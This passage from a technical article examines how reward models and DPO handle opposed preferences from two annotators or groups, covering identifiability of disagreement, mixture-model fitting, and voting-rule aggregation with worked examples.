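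The tuned models followed the same pattern. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with the untuned model's, for this pair of groups and two others (concise against thorough, and friendly against unfriendly). Going from a 1:1 to a 10:1 ratio hardly changed the larger group's win rate, but lowered the smaller group's by 7 to 8 points in all three cases, to between 45% and 46%. By GPT-4's judgement, the smaller group would therefore have been slightly better off with the untuned model. With 50 prompts, none of these differences is reliable on its own, and the agreement between the three cases is stronger evidence.

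*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar split with DPO, using GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, another small open model. During training, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses widened for pairs that reflected the most common preference. For pairs that reflected the least common one, the gap was negative and became more so. When two groups give opposite labels to the same pair, one group's gap is the negative of the other's, so raising one must lower the other.

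### What the impossibility theorem adds

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two policies, the one that would be best for that group alone and the one that comes from pooled labels. They measure both by the group's own expected reward minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. With only two groups, their bound reduces to

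gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − w),

where w is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how differently the two groups choose (0 if they choose alike, 1 if their choices are certain and opposite), and C collects constants that depend on β, the policy and the features of the reward model. The printed proof drops a square. It shows that the error in the reward is at least a multiple of ε(1 − w), and that the gap is at least a multiple of that error squared, so the bound should contain ε²(1 − w)². It still rises with the amount of conflict, and it is still higher for the smaller group.

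There is also an exact expression. Rewriting the group's reward in terms of its own best policy π_u, as DPO does, gives

gap = β · KL(π ‖ π_u)

for any policy π. The gap is zero only if π equals π_u. If two annotators have different best policies, no single policy can bring both gaps to zero, however developers arrive at it. The impossibility therefore comes mainly from having one model for two people, and pooling the labels may add little to it.

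In the first bread example, with utilities of 0, −1 and −4 and β = 1, the pooled policy leaves each annotator with a gap of 0.81. The smallest gap that a single policy can achieve for both is 0.78. The optimal policy for S would leave L with a gap of 2.83. Pooling comes close to the best possible result in this example, but only because the annotators have equal weight and their utilities favour a compromise.

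### How accurate can a single ranking be?

Conflict also limits how well any reward model can score on a test. Suppose two annotators judge the same test pairs without wavering and disagree on a share q of them. On each disputed pair, a ranking agrees with exactly one annotator. On the others it can agree with both. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q, and

mean accuracy ≤ 1 − q/2.

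If the annotators disagree on every pair, the mean is exactly 50%, whatever the ranking.

At a 1:1 ratio, Chakraborty and colleagues' reward model had a mean accuracy of 0.686, so q, the share of pairs on which the groups disagreed, can be at most 0.63. It would be 0.63 if disagreement caused all of the model's errors, and lower if the model also made other mistakes. The paper doesn't report q or whether both groups judged the same pairs, which this limit assumes.

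If they did, the table also shows that the reward model got worse on pairs where the two groups agreed, which an ideal reward model would not do. When a reward model reverses its ranking of a disputed pair, one group gains exactly what the other loses, so the plain average stays the same. Yet the average fell from 0.686 to 0.568 as the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, with the larger group gaining 5 points and the smaller group losing 28. This is possible only if about 17 points moved from the smaller group to the larger on disputed pairs, and both groups lost about 12 points on pairs where they agreed.

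One possible cause is that conflicting labels act as noise when data are limited. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) tested this on simulated control tasks instead of language models by reversing a fixed share of the labels at random. Reversing 25% of the labels halves the margin between any two options but keeps their order, so the Borda ranking would not change with unlimited labels. The trained agents still did significantly worse at landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. On the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, the drop in performance depended on how the program selected the comparisons.

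Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If the larger group gives a share w of the test labels, and the two groups disagree on a share q of comparisons, a ranking that always matches the larger group's preferences can reach an accuracy of 1 − (1 − w)q on the pooled test set. If the larger group gives ten labels for every one from the smaller group, and they disagree on every comparison, that ranking can reach 91% overall while its accuracy for the smaller group is zero.

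### Newer tests

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran the closest recent test of two opposed groups. They compared pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, or college graduates and people with at most a high school education, using survey questions on which the two groups' majorities gave opposite answers. For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which the first group's answer was preferred in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

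Every model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. Some then trained with DPO, some with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers with one another), and some with both. Each DPO comparison was between one group's answer and the other's.

To score a model, Liu and colleagues counted the answers that matched either group and took the share that matched the first. They define amplification as how much further this share is from one half than the first group's share of the training examples. A model that followed the mixture exactly would have an amplification of 0, and one that always gave the larger group's answer would average 25 percentage points over the mixtures from 10% to 90%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the averages ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups, so the models gave the larger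 group's answer more often than its share of the examples, but far from always.

The training method affected amplification more than the model or the pair of groups did. Imitation alone and sequences ending in DPO amplified the larger group's preferences most, and sequences ending in GRPO amplified them least. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers roughly matched the two groups' shares of the training examples. On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the examples in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups.

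In theory, the tuned policy should equal the reference policy when the labels are perfectly balanced. Liu and colleagues gave some DPO training on balanced data to 11 versions of one model, whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. The versions stayed close to where they started, which closely matches the theory, but repeating the imitation stage with roughly balanced data brought them all back to the middle. A developer who balances two groups' labels and then runs DPO will therefore largely preserve whatever leaning the model already had.

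Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, studied conflict between criteria instead of between groups. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't eliminate its error when the labels come from a mixture. For example, if one annotator picks response *a* 90% of the time and an equally active one picks it 10%, the best single prediction is 50%, with an average loss of 0.69 per label. Knowing who gave each label would reduce the loss to 0.33. The ranking can still be sensible despite this error in predicting individual labels, as it was in the first bread example.

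They also trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on comparisons that used nine different criteria. It agreed with the labels for humour 88% of the time, but with those for factual accuracy only 42% and scientific rigour 33%. Some criteria seem to have crowded out others, but the conflict in the training data was unusually strong because the researchers had removed every pair on which all the criteria agreed. A single reward model trained on a much larger general dataset reached 93% on scientific rigour and 80% on average over the same test, so one score per response can evidently serve most of these criteria quite well.

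### When does the larger group win?

Training can favor a compromise only if it appears in the comparisons. Each DPO comparison by Liu and colleagues contained only the two groups' answers, so training never rewarded anything in between. On the questions covered in training, the models seldom gave an answer that matched neither group, in most cases less than 3% of the time. The experiment shows how the models' answers were divided between the two groups' answers, but it can't show whether a model would settle on a compromise.

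When intermediate answers are available, the outcome depends on the annotators' weights and on how sharply they distinguish between answers close to their favourite. If responses are spread evenly along a line, such as coffee temperatures, and each annotator always picks the one nearer their favourite, the share of responses an annotator likes less falls steadily with distance from that favourite. When one annotator provides a fraction w of the labels, a step from their favourite towards the other's lowers the weighted average of the two annotators' shares in proportion to w and raises it in proportion to 1 − w. Any majority, even 51%, therefore puts the majority annotator's favourite first. If the labels are split equally, every response between the two favourites ties.

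A compromise can score highest when annotators' choices are noisy. An annotator who barely distinguishes between a favourite and something close to it loses almost nothing from a small step away from the favourite, while the other annotator gets the full benefit. This is why the highest-scoring coffee is at 1.3 rather than 2.5, even though the hot-coffee drinker gives 60% of the labels. In the first bread example, the larger group's favourite overtakes the medium answer once that group gives a little over 70% of the labels. The 10:1 ratio that Chakraborty and colleagues tested is well past that point. In the second bread example, the medium answer comes last even at equal weights, so any majority of the labels is enough to make that annotator's favourite score highest.

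### Tests with human annotators

Few experiments on this question use labels from real people. No published experiment seems to have trained a large model on the opposed labels of two known people, or two groups, and then had both judge the result.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study with human raters, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers to gender-related prompts on five scales, which gave 27,375 ratings. For training they used only the toxicity and emotional awareness scales, with 5,475 ratings each, and repeated every experiment on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

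Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These differences are small, partly because members of the same group also disagreed with one another a good deal. Demographic groups are therefore a poor stand-in for two annotators with firm and opposite preferences.

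Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings by 23, and taking a majority vote by 16. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 4. The amount of data may explain some of these differences, since keeping every rating leaves several times as many examples as keeping one per answer. But averaging also leaves one per answer and did much better than the majority vote, so the vote probably discards useful information. The scores are GPT-4o-mini's judgments of how toxic the answers were, and they don't show whether the raters on each side of a disagreement got what they wanted.

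*MixDPO* (2026) compares groups within one model more directly. It used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, and then grouped the annotators by education. In both datasets, groups with fewer comparisons tended to have smaller score gaps between the responses they chose and those they rejected. This fits the results with artificial groups, but the comparison doesn't isolate the pairs on which groups disagreed, so the smaller gaps could have other causes, such as less consistent labels from those groups.

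## Can the labels reveal a conflict and tell the two annotators apart?

Pooled labels often can't show whether two annotators want opposite things or have no preference. More labels of the same kind don't help, but two labels from the same person, or a choice among three responses instead of two, can distinguish the two cases.

### Why people label the same pair differently

Two people can give opposite labels without wanting different things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites an analysis of preference datasets by Zhang and colleagues, who found that disagreement often comes from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals, and not just from annotators' mistakes. On the bread question, one annotator may picture a child asking and the other a baker, and they might agree if the prompt said who was asking. If both picture the same reader but still want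 answers of different lengths, they disagree about style. On a riskier question, one annotator may approve of a refusal that the other finds useless. Annotators also sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Developers can average out mistakes by collecting more labels. If the prompt was vague, the model could ask the user what they need. Developers have to choose between the annotators only if there is a lasting difference in what the two want.

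### What an even split can mean

Saravanan and colleagues make the ambiguity exact. Take one pair of responses, a and b, and count a label as +1 if the annotator picks a and −1 if the annotator picks b. Each annotator has an average answer m, which is 1 for someone who always picks a and 0 for someone who picks each half the time. Three quantities then describe the pair:

- μ, the average of m over the annotators, gives the overall direction of preference.
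- τ, the variance of m between annotators, measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the chance that an annotator has no real preference and, if forced to choose, tosses a fair coin.

The share of pooled labels that favour a is (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. For a given μ, any combination with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² produces the same labels. An even split could come from annotators who all waver (τ = 0, α = 0), two firm and opposite annotators (τ = 1, α = 0), or annotators with no preference (τ = 0, α = 1). The 60–40 split on the bread question is hardly more informative, since τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96, the value for the two annotators who never waver.

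This result treats each pair of responses separately. Developers might hope to do better by combining many pairs, on the assumption that each annotator applies the same taste throughout. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this can fail too. They describe each response by a list of features, such as length or tone, and each annotator by a vector θ of weights on those features. An annotator's utility is the weighted sum, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one annotator has weights θ, the other has −θ, and each gives half the labels. If x is the first annotator's utility difference for a pair, the pooled share is

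½σ(x) + ½σ(−x) = ½

for every pair and every θ. The labels don't even show what the annotators disagree about. Two people with opposite views on length produce the same data as two people with opposite views on tone.

The ambiguity remains even when the annotators give unequal numbers of labels. If the first annotator gives 60% of the labels, the pooled share is 0.6σ(x) + 0.4σ(−x), which equals 0.4 + 0.2σ(x). A population in which 20% of people have taste θ and the other 80% have no preference would produce exactly the same share, so pooled labels alone can't distinguish this sharply divided population from a mostly indifferent one.

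Exact opposites are a special case, though. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model in which annotators always answer the same comparison the same way. It proves that single comparisons determine every odd moment of the distribution of tastes, meaning the averages of products of an odd number of weights. This is equivalent to knowing how much more common each taste is than its exact opposite. Only exact opposites cancel in that difference, so pooled labels can in principle identify two annotators who are not exact opposites, given unlimited data, comparisons that vary every feature, and tastes that stay the same across prompts. The three bread answers yield only three percentages, which is far too few. Two annotators also become harder to identify as their tastes get closer to being opposites.

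### A second answer from the same person

Suppose S always prefers short answers and L always prefers long ones. Developers give each annotator two comparisons, a short answer against a long one on why bread rises, and another such pair on why the sky is blue. They keep each person's two answers together, without recording a name. The table shows how often each pattern occurs if S and L are equally common:

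| | Short, short | Short, long | Long, short | Long, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and L, never wavering | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| S and L, each following their taste 90% of the time | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Annotators with no preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Taken one at a time, the comparisons split evenly in all three rows. Only the combination of answers tells the rows apart.

Saravanan and colleagues use the same idea with a single comparison that the same person judges twice. If Y₁ and Y₂ are that person's two answers, then

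τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ².

In the second row of the table, a person's answers match 82% of the time, so E[Y₁Y₂] is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Since μ is zero, τ is also 0.64. Two labels drawn at random from the pool disagree more often than one person's repeated labels do, here 50% of the time versus 18%, and the gap is τ/2.

Having annotators judge the same pairs twice would help to interpret published agreement rates. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. If they had also contradicted themselves 27% of the time, all of that disagreement would have been noise. If they had contradicted themselves 10% of the time, lasting differences between them would have accounted for 17 of the 27 percentage points.

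The formula assumes that only the annotator's taste links the two answers. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a real preference. Developers can space the repeats out, or use different questions that test the same taste, as in the table. The second approach works only if an annotator who wants a short answer about bread also wants one about the sky.

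Repeated answers show how much of the disagreement lasts, but not whether the rest comes from wavering or from having no preference. Telling these apart requires a "no preference" option. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave each question 512 pooled labels, up to 64 repeated pairs, and up to 64 labels with such an option. A rule for deciding whether to average out the noise, personalise or ask for more information was close to chance with only the pooled labels, but reliable with all three kinds of data. The simulated annotators satisfied the theory's assumptions, so this tests how much data the method needs more than how well it fits real people. Guaranteeing a correct decision with 95% probability also takes much more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs for one question with the simulation's settings. Estimating average disagreement over many questions is more realistic for developers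 than classifying each one.

### How many questions are enough?

Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person determines the average taste, and that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of tastes. The proofs assume that annotators have linear utilities and always pick the response they prefer, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. The paper also extends its results for several comparisons per person to noisy choices.

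To estimate the annotators' average taste, developers can represent a comparison by the vector q of differences between the two responses' features. An annotator with weights θ answers 1 if θ·q is positive and 0 otherwise. If developers choose q at random, multiply it by the answer and average over many questions, the result points in the direction of θ. Averaging over annotators as well gives a multiple of their average taste. To estimate how tastes vary around that average, developers can ask the same person two random questions and multiply the two results together. However, each question multiplies the signal by only about 0.4/√d, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the factor is about 0.006 for one question and 0.00004 for two, so the number of annotators required can be very large.

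The result about averages is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' finding that anonymous preferences don't reveal average utility, because the two papers make different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give every annotator's taste vector the same length, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, and they allow comparisons in every direction. Shirali and colleagues let one annotator care much more than another. If S finds long answers slightly tedious and L can't use short ones at all, the equal-length assumption leaves out the most important difference between them.

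Chidambaram and colleagues recommend showing annotators three responses instead of two and asking them to choose the best. Suppose S has utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for short, medium and long answers, and L has the reverse. In pairwise comparisons, their pooled labels split 50–50 for every pair. When all three answers are on offer, S and L each pick the medium one only 12% of the time, so the pooled shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. Indifferent annotators would also split every pair 50–50, but they would pick each of the three answers a third of the time.

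One person of mixed taste could also produce those three-way shares. But under the Luce rule, removing a third response doesn't change the ratio between the other two, so this person would pick short over medium 79% of the time. In the pooled labels of S and L, short beats medium only 50% of the time. Pairs and triples together therefore rule out a single annotator who follows the Luce rule.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. One choice per person, among at least three options, determines the whole distribution of tastes if utilities are linear and choices follow the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options. The features must also vary freely around zero, people's tastes must be unrelated to which responses they see, and extreme tastes must be rare enough. Two pairwise labels per person can also suffice, as the theorem by Ge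 and colleagues shows. Chidambaram and colleagues state that no finite number of pairwise labels is enough, but their proof covers only one label per person.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices can't reveal how utilities are correlated, for example whether people who like short answers tend to dislike long ones. If every response has the same average utility, each response in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations are. Best-of-three choices determine both the averages and the correlations, up to a shift and a change of scale that never affect choices. The utilities of two annotators with firm and opposite tastes don't follow a normal distribution, so this theorem doesn't cover them directly, but it shows that pairwise choices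 have this limitation outside the logit model too.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. Ge and colleagues prove that one such graded comparison per person is enough to determine the distribution, for almost any threshold at which a preference counts as strong. Their result again relies on the equal-length assumption, which gives "strong" the same meaning for everyone. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as a signal that developers can collect without asking annotators anything extra. If people decide faster when they feel strongly, an even split would suggest a conflict when the answers are quick and indifference when they are slow. Developers would have to allow for reading ability and text length, which also affect speed.

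### Fitting two models without names

If an old dataset has no record of who gave each label, developers can still try to fit two annotators to it. Dumoulin and colleagues did this for their simulated iced-coffee and hot-coffee drinkers. They made two copies of the starting model and added a tiny amount of random noise to each. Without the noise, the copies would have received identical updates and stayed identical. The predicted chance that a beats b was then

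w · p₁(a)/(p₁(a) + p₁(b)) + (1 − w) · p₂(a)/(p₂(a) + p₂(b)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two copies' distributions and w is the first copy's weight. They trained this mixture with the usual loss on the pooled labels. It recovered both drinkers' preference distributions, although the data contained no identities.

The same approach failed on the task with short and long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the theory suggests one. Both coffee drinkers reject extremely cold and extremely hot coffee, which keeps their labels from cancelling. The sentence annotators' preferences nearly cancel, so their labels contain little information that a mixture model can use to tell them apart. A language model also has far more ways to fit the data wrongly than a small network that models one number. The approach also requires developers to know the number of annotators or groups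 in advance.

Several labels from each person make the task easier, even if nobody knows which group the person belongs to. Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for such problems. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt it to DPO:

1. Start with one copy of the reference policy for each supposed type of annotator, and give the copies equal weight.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each copy makes all of that person's labels. Multiply by the copy's weight and rescale, so that the results add up to one. These are the probabilities that the annotator belongs to each type.
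3. Set each copy's new weight to its average probability over the annotators. Retrain each copy on everyone's labels, counting each label in proportion to the probability that its author belongs to that type.
4. Repeat from the second step.

Suppose the first copy gives short answers a 60% chance of winning and the second gives them 40%. An annotator who has picked one short answer has a 60% probability of belonging to the first type. After five such picks the probability is 88%, and after twenty it is above 99.9%. Even two poor initial models can therefore sort annotators well if each person has given enough labels.

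Chakraborty and colleagues also use expectation-maximisation, but to learn several reward models, and Chidambaram and colleagues describe this version as hard clustering. Hard clustering assigns each annotator entirely to the model that best predicts their labels, and each model then trains only on its own group. This is simpler than soft assignment, but it treats a 60% guess as a certainty, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. The soft version is also sensitive to its starting point, so Chidambaram and colleagues start it from a rough clustering.

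They tested the method on three simulated personalities, who chose between short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". Two personalities were exact opposites and each supplied 30% of the users, while the third supplied 40%. Each user made only one choice. The table shows how often the best of the resulting models agreed with each personality:

| | First personality | Its exact opposite | Third personality |
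|---|---|---|---|
| Personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| Expectation-maximisation, best of three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Expectation-maximisation, pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |

When the labels compared pairs of responses, the method was hardly better than chance for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. Choices among three responses helped, but the result was still far below that with known personalities. Part of that gap may exist because the models for known personalities were trained on a large dataset. The single model did well for the third personality, probably because the labels of the two opposites cancelled out.

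A second test used opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per simulated user. Expectation-maximisation averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a single model and 74.0% for models trained with each user's country known. Its models separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones by wider margins, but were right only slightly more often. Knowing the country added only one percentage point, so the four countries' answers probably don't conflict enough to test the method properly.

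### Detecting a conflict without separating the annotators

Developers may only want to know which responses are controversial. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the response differently because of something missing from the model's input.

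Pooled labels can reveal a conflict if the annotators agree on other responses. Suppose both annotators prefer a good answer to a bad one, but one ranks a third answer above both and the other ranks it below both. The third answer then wins half its comparisons against the good answer and half against the bad one. A single score can't fit this pattern, because any score that ties with the good answer must beat the bad one. A wide distribution of scores, centred between those of the good and bad answers, fits much better.

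Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Raters preferred helpful and honest answers in one part of the data, and answers that did not comply with harmful requests in the other. The combined data don't identify which standard a rater used, so the two standards act like two anonymous annotators. The method uses low explained variance as a warning sign. Explained variance is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It is close to 1 if each response has a well-defined score, and it falls when hidden differences between raters spread the scores out. The method detected the mixture and gave uncertain scores where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted.

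The researchers also used the uncertainty to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers penalised responses with widely spread scores, the reward model became much less likely to score the jailbroken answer higher. This precaution is sensible when one side of the conflict is about safety. With S and L, it would favour medium answers if their scores were less spread out, and neither annotator may want that.

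Like other methods that rely on pooled labels, score distributions can miss a conflict. If S and L disagree about every pair, all responses tie, and narrow distributions fit as well as wide ones. Even when the distributions for short and long answers are correctly wide, they don't show that the people who like one are the people who dislike the other. And if annotators find the third answer in the example impossible to compare with the other two, they will produce the same even splits without any conflict. Developers can therefore use the method to find where they need to ask annotators more questions.

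### When the two annotators are known

Most of these difficulties disappear if developers record who gave each label. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving every annotator an ID and making the model's predictions depend on it. The ID can be a random code, so developers don't need to store anyone's name. They can then fit r₁ to the first annotator's labels and r₂ to the second's, with the same logistic loss as before. If there are too few labels for two separate reward models, the two can share most of a network and differ only in a small part. Halpern and colleagues describe methods of this kind for personalising models to many users. Comparing r₁ and r₂ on new pairs shows where the annotators are likely to disagree, including on questions that only one of them has labelled.

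Recording which annotator gave each label takes only one extra column in the dataset and is much more reliable than trying to recover the identities later. Repeating a few comparisons and offering a "no preference" option would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise. Age, location or other background information is a weaker substitute for the annotator's identity, and it helps only if it predicts which side a person takes.

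Knowing both annotators' preferences doesn't determine what the model should do. Shirali and colleagues show that feedback from every type of user allows training to find the policy with the highest average reward, but someone still has to decide that average reward is the right goal. The two fitted rewards also may not be on the same scale. If S picks the short answer 97% of the time, r₁ puts it 3.5 points ahead of the long one. If L picks the long answer 73% of the time, r₂ puts it 1 point ahead. Adding the two rewards favours S, but we can't tell from the labels whether S cares more than L or is just more consistent.

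## Can a voting rule settle a disagreement between two people?

Pairwise labels don't show how strongly either annotator feels. Voting rules don't need this information because they use only each annotator's ranking of the responses. But a rule applied to one contested pair at a time can only produce a tie or one annotator's choice. The Borda count and similar rules produce compromises by also using the other responses in each ranking, so the result depends on which responses the developers sampled.

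Suppose the developers sample four responses, A, B, C and D. Annotator S ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and annotator L ranks them D, B, C, A. When shown two responses, each annotator always picks the one they rank higher. They disagree about five of the six pairs and agree only that B is better than C.

### Majority rule

If S and L have equal weight, one response beats another by majority only when both annotators prefer it. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to describe every pattern of wins that two voters can produce. In the example, B beats C and the other five pairs tie. A, B and D are Pareto-optimal and unbeaten, so majority rule can't choose among them.

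Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that reverses as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. With two voters, any ranking reverses one preference for each pair they disagree on. For a pair they agree on, it reverses none if it follows their shared preference and two if it doesn't. In the example, the voters agree only that B belongs above C, so every ranking with B above C reverses five preferences. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings do this, including S's own and L's own, and they all tie for best. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with four voters, which means that no known method is fast for every long list. Bachmeier and colleagues note that with two voters, either voter's own ranking is already optimal.

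Unequal weights break the ties, but always in favour of the person with more weight. If S gives 51% of the labels, S has the majority on every contested pair, so majority rule and Kemeny's rule both return S's ranking, just as they would if S gave 99%.

Majority voting among three or more people can also produce a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Two equally weighted people with consistent rankings can't produce one, because a majority requires both to agree, so each would have to hold all three preferences. But pooled labels can form a cycle if the annotators sometimes waver and have unequal weights. Suppose S gives 60% of the labels and has utilities of 1.7, 0.85 and 0 for short, medium and long answers, while L's utilities are 0, 2 and 4. If both follow the Bradley–Terry model, the labels favour short over long 51.5% of the time, long over medium 53.2%, and medium over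 short 53.2%. Short beats long because S gives more of the labels, while the other two results match L's preferences because L is more consistent. Every answer then loses to another, which is one argument for choosing among them at random, as maximal lotteries do.

### Arrow's theorem with two annotators

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any rule that turns the annotators' rankings into one overall ranking, with ties allowed. It uses four conditions:

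- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for any rankings the annotators might have.
- *Unanimity:* if both annotators prefer a to b, the overall ranking puts a above b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the overall order of a and b depends only on how each annotator ranks a against b.
- *No dictator:* neither annotator gets their way on every pair regardless of what the other wants.

With three or more responses, no rule meets all four conditions.

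The proof is short for two annotators. Suppose a rule meets the first three conditions and treats every disagreement as a tie. If S ranks A, B, C and L ranks B, C, A, then A ties with both B and C. In a ranking, B and C would then have to tie, but both annotators prefer B. So one annotator must win some contested pair. Say S wins A against B. Now let S rank A, B, C, and let L rank B first. The rule puts A above B because S wins that pair, and B above C because both annotators agree. A is therefore above C, however L ranks those two. By independence, S always wins A against C. The same argument with other triples shows that S wins every pair, which makes S a dictator.

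With equal weights, majority rule meets all four conditions but doesn't produce a ranking. In the example, A ties with both B and C although B beats C. With unequal weights, majority rule returns the ranking of the annotator with more weight, which makes that annotator a dictator. Kemeny's rule with equal weights leaves several tied rankings, and any fixed way of choosing among them either always follows one annotator or violates independence.

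Another option is to give up unrestricted domain. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* suggests assuming that preferences are single-peaked, for instance that each annotator has an ideal length and likes answers less the further their length is from it. With an odd number of voters, majority rule then picks the middle voter's favourite. Two equally weighted annotators have no middle voter, so no answer beats either of their favourites or anything in between.

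### The Borda count and fallback bargaining

The Borda count, which reward training on pooled labels follows, gives up independence. With one point for each response ranked lower, the example gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from S | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from L | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Borda total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B wins. If each response's score can be fitted independently, a reward model trained on these labels scores B 0.53 higher than A and D. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy over the four responses, the fine-tuned model produces B 99% of the time.

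S prefers A to B and L prefers B to A, yet B gets more points because L ranks C between B and A, so L's preference counts for two points and S's for only one. *Aggregation* gives a weaker version of independence that the Borda count does satisfy. This version allows the choice between two responses to depend on how many others each annotator ranks between them. That number may partly reflect how strongly the annotator feels, but it also depends on which responses the developers sampled.

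For two equally weighted annotators who never waver, contested pairs don't affect the Borda order at all, because each response in the pair gets one point. With m responses on the list, the total is

m − 1 + (responses that both annotators rank lower) − (responses that both rank higher).

B wins only because it beats C, which neither annotator would choose. Without C, the other three responses get two points each, and the tuned model writes each of them a third of the time.

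The same formula makes the Borda count agree with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by majority wins minus majority losses. With more voters, the two rules often disagree. Halpern and colleagues point out that replacing labels with the majority verdict before training turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule. For two firm annotators of equal weight, this does not change the ranking if a tie counts as half a win.

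The Borda count doesn't automatically reproduce the ranking of a 51% majority. If S gives a share w of the labels, the weighted scores are 3w for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 3(1 − w) for D. B stays ahead of A until S gives two thirds of the labels, and above that share the Borda order is exactly S's ranking. If C is removed from the list, however, S needs only a bare majority to put A first.

In fallback bargaining, both annotators instead go down their rankings one step at a time until they have accepted a response in common. At the first step S accepts only A and L accepts only D. At the second step both add B, so B wins. de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, give an equivalent formula. Each response gets one score per annotator, equal to the number of responses that annotator ranks below it, and the response whose lower score is highest wins. The winner is always Pareto-optimal,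 because any response that both annotators prefer would have come up earlier on both lists. It is also never far down either list, because their accepted sets must overlap once each annotator has accepted more than half of the responses.

Fallback bargaining still picks B if C is not on the list, but it too violates independence. If A and B are the only responses, they tie. Adding either C or D makes B the winner. C helps B because both annotators rank C below B, and D helps because it makes B a compromise between two extremes. De Clippel and Eliaz call these the attraction effect and the compromise effect. They cite experiments in which individuals show both effects when choosing between options that differ on two criteria, such as an apartment's distance from work and the quality of nearby schools. Violating independence is not obviously irrational, since a single person weighing two considerations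 does it too.

Near-copies are a more serious problem because they can change the result of fallback bargaining as well as the Borda winner. For example, if both annotators rank three paraphrases of A just below A, the paraphrases push B further down S's list, so A wins.

| Rule | Result with equal weights | First choice if S gives 51% of the labels | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A, B and D unbeaten | A | A consistent ranking, or no dictator if weights differ |
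| Kemeny's rule | 12 tied rankings | A | A single ranking, or no dictator if weights differ |
| Borda count | B | B | Independence |
| Fallback bargaining | B | B | Independence |

Fallback bargaining has no weights, so it treats someone who gave 10% of the labels the same as someone who gave 90%. It also requires a record of who gave each label. With a separate reward model for each annotator, developers could rank a batch of sampled responses by each model's scores and favour the response whose lower rank is highest. This uses only the order of the scores, so the two reward models can have different scales.

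### Keeping only the labels on which both annotators agree

Developers could also discard every contested pair. In the example, only the labels for B over C would remain. The scores of A and D would no longer affect the loss, so they would depend on the model's starting point and how it generalises from other examples.

When two annotators disagree about a pair of responses, keeping both labels pulls the responses' scores together, because the logistic loss on an even split is smallest when the scores are equal. If the developers discard both labels instead, the model can strongly favour either response without increasing the loss.

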